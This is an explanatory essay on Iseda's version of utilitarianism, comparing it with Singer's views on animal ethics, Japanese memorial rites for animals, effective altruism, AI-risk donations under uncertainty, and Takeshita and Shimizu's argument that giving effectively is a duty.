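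Sayuri Kubota (久保田), in *動物倫理と広く共有された道徳的信念*, says that hardly anyone doubts it is wrong to kill a stray cat or starve a pet. Article 2 of Japan's animal protection law forbids killing, injuring or tormenting animals "without good reason" (みだりに), and Asano thinks people really disagree about which acts that phrase covers. If most people think food is a good reason to kill animals, their rules do not conflict and eating meat stays in the settled domain.

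Their judgements about particular cases are less consistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* mentions the public outrage over puppy mills, where breeders keep dogs in bad conditions. When people are told that conditions on factory farms are as bad or worse, they usually answer that those are "just animals". This looks like a conflict that could move factory farming into the unsettled domain. Even there, the result would depend on whether the happiness of hens and pigs is counted. Iseda's statement of utilitarianism mentions the happiness of the people concerned. But a utilitarian would need a reason to leave animals out, and Singer argues that there isn't one.

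In 2011 Iseda asked a related question, why animal rights are persuasive, and proposed a view he called ethical attributor contextualism. The term comes from the theory of knowledge, where he also works on contextualism. Attributor contextualists think that whether you can truly say somebody knows something depends on the standards that apply in your context. Normally you can truly say that you know where your car is. If a friend asks how you can be sure that nobody has stolen it in the last hour, the standards rise, and it may no longer be true to say that you know.

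An ethical version would treat claims about rights in a similar way. Suppose a teacher asks her class what justifies treating a pig worse than a human baby. In that setting, "It's only a pig" is not an adequate answer, and the claim that pigs have rights starts to seem compelling. At dinner nobody asks, and the usual standards apply. This would explain how someone can find no fault with the argument for animal rights in the afternoon and eat pork in the evening without feeling any contradiction. It would not show that eating the pork is all right, because the pig suffered just as much whichever standards the diners apply. Singer would say that the teacher's question still needs an answer at dinner, even if nobody asks it.

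### Why Singer distrusts intuitions

Singer gives moral intuitions much less authority than Iseda does. Critics of utilitarianism often argue that the theory must be false because it requires acts we know would be wrong. In a 2005 article that Kim discusses, Singer replies that this argument works only as long as nobody questions the judgement that the act is wrong. Kim imagines a society where everyone thinks that doctors should not give cancer patients false test results. Giving false results must be wrong for some reason beyond this agreement, such as a duty not to lie to patients.

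Singer also rejects reflective equilibrium, the American philosopher John Rawls's method of adjusting moral principles and considered judgements until they fit each other. He objects that considered judgements mostly come from intuitions, so the method can't correct mistaken intuitions. He uses research by the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Joshua Greene, who found that emotions influence moral judgement. He thinks such research can show where a moral belief comes from, but can't justify a moral principle.

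Singer still needs a starting point, and he takes it from Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian. Sidgwick thought it self-evident that, from the point of view of the universe, one individual's good matters no more than another's. Singer has kept equal consideration of interests while changing his mind about much else. He used to doubt that moral judgements state truths that reason can discover, and he has given up preference utilitarianism for a version that measures well-being by pleasure and pain. Amin Abboud, one of the critics Kim cites, complains that Singer calls such principles self-evident without explaining why they are not intuitions too. Singer can reply that an abstract principle is less likely than disgust or loyalty to be a leftover of evolution. That is a reason to trust the principle more, but it doesn't prove that the principle should always override a firm belief about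 a particular case.

Iseda is closer to Rawls. In the title of a 1999 paper, he described wide reflective equilibrium, which also takes background theories into account, as a form of modest foundationalism. A modest foundationalist treats some beliefs as justified from the start, without deriving them from others, but is prepared to revise them. On this approach, the belief that humans come first has some initial credibility, and Singer has to give us enough reason to abandon it.

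Iseda and Singer both learned the two-level theory from Hare, so they agree that people should not constantly calculate the effects of their actions. Lori Gruen, another critic, warned that constant impartiality could damage people's relationships and leave everyone worse off. Singer answered that a public moral code may allow some partiality when this does more good overall. Singer thinks the code must be justified by its effects, while Iseda does not require firm intuitions to pass that test.

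### Gratitude and memorial rites

Whaling villages in Japan have put up memorial stones for whales since the early Edo period (seventeenth century). Slaughterhouses now have them too, and Buddhist priests read sutras for the souls of the animals. Iseda has been speaking and writing about these rites (供養, *kuyo*) since 2010, often to researchers who experiment on animals. In a 2019 talk called "Being grateful for sacrifices of animals", he described Japanese animal ethics as a kind of relational ethics.

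Relational ethics bases what we owe another being on our relationship with it, not only on what it can feel or think. On this view, someone who eats whale meat has benefited from the whale's death and so owes it gratitude, however intelligent whales turn out to be. Singer would first ask how much the whale suffered and what it lost. For him, the relationship matters only if it affects somebody's well-being.

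Iseda published *Japanese Animal Ethics and Whaling* (2021) in a collection from the National Museum of Ethnology in Osaka. In the *Preface*, Nobuhiro Kishigami (岸上, 2021) says that Iseda considers the history of animal ethics in Japan and explores how Japanese and Western thinking differ. This makes the paper sound mainly descriptive, but Iseda has wanted more than a description for some time. Asano reports that at the end of the manga textbook, Iseda suggests starting from memorial rites to construct an animal ethics that Japanese people can accept wholeheartedly. Asano guesses that Iseda thinks such an ethics would be nice to have, but that nobody has managed it yet. Iseda seems to endorse the project without claiming that gratitude already justifies whaling or eating meat.

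The obvious reply from a follower of Singer is that the rites come too late. Two egg farms could hold the same memorial service every autumn while one keeps its hens in small cages and the other lets them walk about outside. That difference matters enormously to the hens, and the service has no effect on it. In *反種差別論証*, the organization Animal Ethics answers appeals to special relationships more generally. It argues that reasons for giving animals less than full consideration also apply to some humans. A hermit with no family or friends has no such ties, but that doesn't entitle us to hurt him.

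A critic could also argue from history that the Japanese changed their ethics to suit their diet. Buddhists in other parts of East Asia still commonly argue against eating meat. In modern Japan, where most people and even many priests eat meat, gratitude for the animal's sacrifice has largely replaced those arguments.

Iseda could meet the first objection by extending the relationship to the animal's lifetime. A farmer who owes his hens gratitude after they die presumably also owes them something while they are laying eggs, and that seems to include at least a decent life. This would bring Iseda close to Singer on cages, though probably not on killing. It might also persuade people whom Singer can't. Kubota worries that arguments from equality put people off caring about animals at all, because they seem to deny that humans come first. She examines the work of Tzachi Zamir, who defends animal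 liberation without denying human priority. Since Singer judges moral codes by their results, he has no reason to object to an appeal to gratitude if it gets hens out of cages, but he would first want to see that it does.

Iseda was still working on the subject in February 2026, when he gave a talk on the origins of the "ethics of *itadakimasu*", the word of thanks that Japanese people say before they eat.

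## What has Iseda said about effective altruism and AI risk, and where does he stand in Japan?

Iseda reviewed *The Buddhist and the Ethicist* (2023), by Singer and Shih Chao-hwei, for the March 2025 issue of the journal *イギリス哲学研究* (Studies in British Philosophy). Kyoto University's list of his writings shows that he wrote the review by invitation. The list gives only the review's title, so it doesn't show whether he favours or opposes effective altruism.

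Buddhistdoor Global's *Book Review* describes the book as a "thoughtful and heartfelt dialogue" between Singer and a pioneering Taiwanese nun. The subtitle mentions both effective altruism and engaged Buddhism, which applies Buddhist teaching to social problems such as poverty and war. Iseda was an obvious choice as reviewer, since he has written about Singer for thirty years and about Buddhist memorial rites for animals for fifteen. But the book may have been awkward for his work on the rites, because Buddhist nuns in Taiwan don't eat meat, while many of the Japanese priests who pray for slaughtered animals do.

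None of the titles of his papers and shorter writings mentions cause prioritization or longtermism.

### What his theory implies for comparing causes

Readers have to infer how Iseda would compare causes from his unsettled-domain utilitarianism. This theory keeps widely shared moral rules and compares consequences only where those rules leave a question open. Many choices that effective altruists study are open in this sense. Nearly everyone agrees that it is good to protect children from disease, but no shared rule settles whether a donor should pay for bednets or vitamin A capsules. Under Iseda's theory, the donor should pay for whichever makes people happier, and so should look at the evidence. He and Singer should agree on this.

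They could disagree about what a charity may do to get the money. Suppose people have given a charity $550,000 to rebuild houses after an earthquake. Takeshita and Shimizu cite GiveWell's estimate that giving about $5,500 to the Against Malaria Foundation saves one life, so the charity's director could save about 100 people by secretly sending the money there. But nearly everyone thinks a charity must spend donations on what it promised. On Iseda's theory this rule settles the matter, and the director may only ask donors to support malaria work next time. Hare would probably have agreed because charities that break their promises lose donors, but Iseda's conclusion doesn't depend on that prediction.

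Comparisons between people and animals are harder. Takeshita and Shimizu cite an estimate that each dollar given to The Humane League, which campaigns against cages, improves a year of life for ten hens. They also cite an estimate that giving to it may do 10 to 100 times as much good as giving to the Against Malaria Foundation. The second estimate depends on disputed assumptions, including that species makes no moral difference, and there is little evidence about how well animal charities work.

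If people share a rule that any human need comes before any animal's, even a hundredfold advantage is irrelevant under Iseda's theory. But they probably don't share a rule this broad. People who would rescue a child from a fire before a dog also give money to animal shelters while children elsewhere die of malaria, and hardly anyone blames them. The shared rule seems to cover emergencies but not donations. If so, it doesn't settle the choice between hens and bednets, and the estimates matter, provided the hens' happiness counts at all.

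The theory gives less support to Singer's claim that we have a duty to give. Most people think that giving a large part of your income to strangers is admirable but optional. If that is a settled rule, someone who keeps the money does nothing wrong. A follower of Singer could answer that this rule conflicts with another shared rule, that we must rescue a child drowning in a pond. But the two conflict only if the rule about rescue extends to children far away, and people disagree about whether it does. Iseda's theory therefore fits better with MacAskill's version of effective altruism, which covers only how to use money that someone has decided to give.

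Few shared rules cover people who will live thousands of years from now, so the theory would leave most choices about them to calculations based mostly on guesses.

### AI and the responsibility of engineers

On 26 December 2022, Iseda gave an invited lecture on AI and automation to the Kansai branch of the Engineering Academy of Japan. According to its title, he approached the subject from the history and philosophy of engineering ethics. The titles of his talks and papers don't show whether he has discussed AI risk as an EA cause. He gave the lecture less than a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it would be a poor guide to his views on the far more capable systems that followed.

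Engineering ethics starts from what engineers owe the public, whereas effective altruists usually ask where extra money or work would do the most good. A standard teaching case in engineering ethics is the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision. In the usual textbook version, Ford calculated that paying for the deaths would be cheaper than making the tanks safer. In 2016, Iseda published an article on how to teach this case and gave a talk on the tension between telling the story accurately and making it useful to students.

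In a 2008 paper, he proposed using pride to foster professional integrity among Japanese engineers. In 2013, he lectured to a robotics programme on pride and contract as two ways of understanding engineering ethics.

This approach could lead to different advice from an effective altruist's. Suppose an engineer believes her company is about to release a dangerous AI system, and somebody less careful will take her job if she resigns. An effective altruist would compare the results of her staying and leaving, and might advise her to stay. An engineer who takes pride in her profession may refuse to approve the system even if refusing changes nothing. Iseda's utilitarianism doesn't settle which choice is right unless engineers and the public already share a rule about when to refuse.

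### When nobody knows the probabilities

Effective altruists who give priority to AI risk usually rely on expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Iseda has worked for many years on what to do when the evidence doesn't support a single probability. In July 2024 he gave a talk in Korea about decisions under Knightian uncertainty. The term is named after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished measurable risks, such as those of roulette, from uncertainties that people can't measure.

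In 2006 Iseda published a paper on E-admissibility, a rule proposed by the American philosopher Isaac Levi. Levi thought that someone with poor evidence could reasonably hold a range of probabilities. An option is E-admissible if it has the highest expected value for at least one way of assigning probabilities within that range.

An invented example shows how this could affect a donor. At GiveWell's estimate, $5.5 million spent on bednets saves about 1,000 lives. Suppose that the same money could instead pay for research that slightly reduces the chance of an AI disaster that would kill all 8 billion people alive. If the research lowers that chance by *p*, then

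expected lives saved = 8,000,000,000 × *p*

The research is better than the bednets if *p* is greater than 1 in 8 million. Suppose that reasonable estimates of *p* range from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a million. The research then saves between 80 and 8,000 lives on average. An effective altruist who gives the two ends equal weight expects it to save 4,040 lives and pays for it. On Levi's rule both options are admissible, because each is best for some reasonable value of *p*. The donor can then choose on other grounds, such as which option has the better worst case, which would favour the bednets.

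Iseda does not necessarily reject betting on small chances of saving the world. A Bayesian can accept a very small probability and multiply it by a very large number, and the title of his paper on Levi's rule does not show that he accepts the rule. In a 2023 article, he also studied how scientists use subjective probabilities in the reports of the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate change. Estimates of AI risk also rest largely on expert judgement, but with much less data behind them.

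Levi's rule would weaken Iseda's case that utilitarianism always gives an answer. A donor who accepts a range of probabilities may end up with two answers, even though she has made no mistake and doesn't disagree with anyone.

### How effective altruism reached Japanese readers

Japanese publishers have translated the movement's main books:

| Original | Japanese edition | Publisher |
|---|---|---|
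| Singer, *The Most Good You Can Do* | 2015 | NHK Publishing |
| MacAskill, *Doing Good Better* | 2018 | Misuzu Shobo |
| Singer, *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* | 2018 | Keiso Shobo |
| MacAskill, *What We Owe the Future* | 2024 | Misuzu Shobo |

MacAskill defends longtermism in *What We Owe the Future*, and the Japanese subtitle uses the Japanese word for it, 長期主義. Keiso Shobo also published Iseda's 2012 book on ethical theory.

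In the Keiso Shobo edition (勁草書房, 2018), a hopeful preface precedes Singer's argument. About 20% of the world's children died before the age of five in 1960, 10% in 1990, and close to 5% when the preface was written. That still meant 6.3 million deaths a year, mostly from preventable or treatable illnesses such as diarrhoea, pneumonia and malaria. The preface treats the decline as proof that aid works, but it is weaker evidence than that because many poor countries also became richer over the same period. Trials of particular treatments are better evidence, and GiveWell relies heavily on them.

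Some Japanese writers were unimpressed by effective altruism. Asa Ito's chapter in a 2021 book on what altruism is draws on the experience of caregivers. Takeshita and Shimizu cite it as an example of the common view that effective altruism is utilitarian. They agree with her that it would be wrong to pour in resources without considering carefully whether they help the recipients, but reply that effective altruists mostly don't work this way.

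### Takeshita and Shimizu's case for a duty

Takeshita and Shimizu, both at Hokkaido University, defend a stronger claim than MacAskill's definition contains. They argue that acting as an effective altruist is sometimes a moral duty, and that both consequentialists and Kantians should accept this. Their argument from consequentialism has five steps:

1. By MacAskill's definition, an effective altruist act is an evidence-based attempt to produce as much well-being as possible with the available resources.
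2. In some situations, people can expect to do far more good if they look for evidence first. Choosing a charity and choosing a career are the main examples.
3. In these situations, the effective altruist act is the one with the best prospect of producing the most well-being from a given amount of resources.
4. According to a standard form of consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best prospect of producing the most well-being.
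5. So in these situations, once the amount is fixed, we have a duty to act as effective altruists.

The first and fourth steps are definitions, so the argument depends on the factual claims between them. Takeshita and Shimizu support the second step with research showing that a few charities do far more good than the rest. But they also mention an objection by Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears that even a carefully researched donation may make no difference, for instance if a billionaire would otherwise have covered whatever the charity still needed. Takeshita and Shimizu leave it open whether giving to the charities GiveWell recommends is the best choice.

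Like Iseda's theory, their second step limits the calculation to some decisions. They would calculate when research would greatly improve the result, whereas he would do so only when shared rules don't already settle the question. Neither approach requires a cost-benefit analysis in the pond case. They give different answers in the earthquake case, where research would improve the result enormously but a shared rule forbids using it.

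Takeshita and Shimizu then change the features of standard consequentialism one at a time to see whether the duty survives. The most interesting change allows people to give extra weight to those close to them. On the version they examine, an act is wrong only if some other act is better both when everyone counts equally and when closer people count for more. They illustrate it with four acts that cost the person doing them the same amount:

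| Act | Benefit to others, counted equally | Benefit to others, weighted by closeness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 50 |
| 2 | 70 | 65 |
| 3 | 80 | 55 |
| 4 | 30 | 20 |

The first act is best impartially, and the second is best for someone who favours those close to her. The third is best in neither column, but no single act beats it in both, so it is also permissible. This weakens the duty considerably. Takeshita and Shimizu reply that if strangers counted for somewhat more, the first act would be best in both columns and the only right one. That is true, but people who favour their families will want to know why strangers should count for that much.

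Another version is rule consequentialism, which Takeshita and Shimizu take from the British philosopher Brad Hooker. He holds that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that would have the best expected results once about 90% of people had absorbed them, taking into account the burden of teaching them. Teaching everyone to investigate charities might be too burdensome. But GiveWell does most of this research for donors, so Takeshita and Shimizu think the best rules would include a duty to give effectively where such help is available. Hooker suggests that well-off people could learn to give 1% to 10% of their income. Iseda also gives rules a central place, but he keeps the ones people already share, and hardly any society shares a duty to give effectively.

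### The argument from Kant

Kant derives the duty to promote other people's happiness from a test of what everyone could consistently will. We all want help when we are in trouble, so we can't consistently will that nobody ever helps anyone. Takeshita and Shimizu claim only that in typical cases, such as global health, someone who carries out this duty carefully and impartially will do what an effective altruist would.

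They acknowledge two gaps. First, motive matters to Kant, so a person who gives to the best charity to impress her friends has done nothing of moral worth, even though her donation saves children's lives. Second, Kant's duty is to help individual people pursue happiness as they understand it, not to maximize total happiness.

The second gap seems more serious than they allow. Suppose the same money could cure one person of blindness or a hundred people of a painful infection. The Kantian has to choose a good treatment for whomever she helps, but the duty to help each person doesn't require her to add up the benefits. Effective altruists have to add and compare benefits whenever they rank causes, so the Kantian argument supports their attention to evidence better than it supports their rankings.

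The difference shows in their discussion of GiveDirectly, a charity that passes on about 90 cents of every dollar as cash. GiveWell uses cash transfers as a baseline and gives its top recommendation only to programmes it estimates are about ten times as cost-effective. Donors who want only to maximize well-being should therefore choose those programmes over GiveDirectly. Takeshita and Shimizu think Kantians have more reason to choose GiveDirectly, because the recipients decide for themselves what to buy. Iseda's theory would probably favour the bednets, since handing them out breaks no shared rule about respecting people's choices.

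The two approaches differ even more over animals. A consequentialist who counts the suffering of hens may have to donate to help them before helping people, and Takeshita and Shimizu say that the movement might then need a major rethink. Kant thought that we have no duties to animals, although some recent Kantians disagree.

The two approaches differ less on how much to give. A simple consequentialist calculation implies that you should give until another dollar would hurt you as much as it helped someone else. Takeshita and Shimizu think most people who tried this would burn out and stop, so they recommend starting with a modest amount and increasing it gradually. Kant sets no exact amount, but he lets people look after their own happiness, partly because people in desperate need cannot help others.

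### Where Iseda fits in

Takeshita and Shimizu do not cite Iseda, although they move in the same academic circles as he does. They first presented the paper at a meeting of the Japanese association for applied philosophy, to which he belongs, and they thank Nobuo Kurata, who has reviewed Iseda's books.

The philosophers who do discuss Iseda's utilitarianism are mostly interested in Hare. Makoto Ikeda credits Iseda and Shibasaki (柴崎文一) with advancing Japanese research on Hare in the 1990s, after pioneering studies by Uchii and Yamauchi in the 1970s. Yahata uses Iseda's theory to discuss how to train teachers, and Asano has criticized Iseda's work on animals. Kanzaki calls both Iseda and Sato devotees of Hare, but notes that they interpret him quite differently. Iseda was still taking part in these debates in July 2024, when he spoke at a discussion of a new Japanese book on Hare and asked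 whether philosophers had unjustly neglected Hare's first book, *The Language of Morals*.

His university profile lists fifteen academic societies, including ones for ethics, risk research and human-animal relations. It lists no effective altruist organization, but professors rarely put such memberships on a university page, so this is only weak evidence that he doesn't belong to one.
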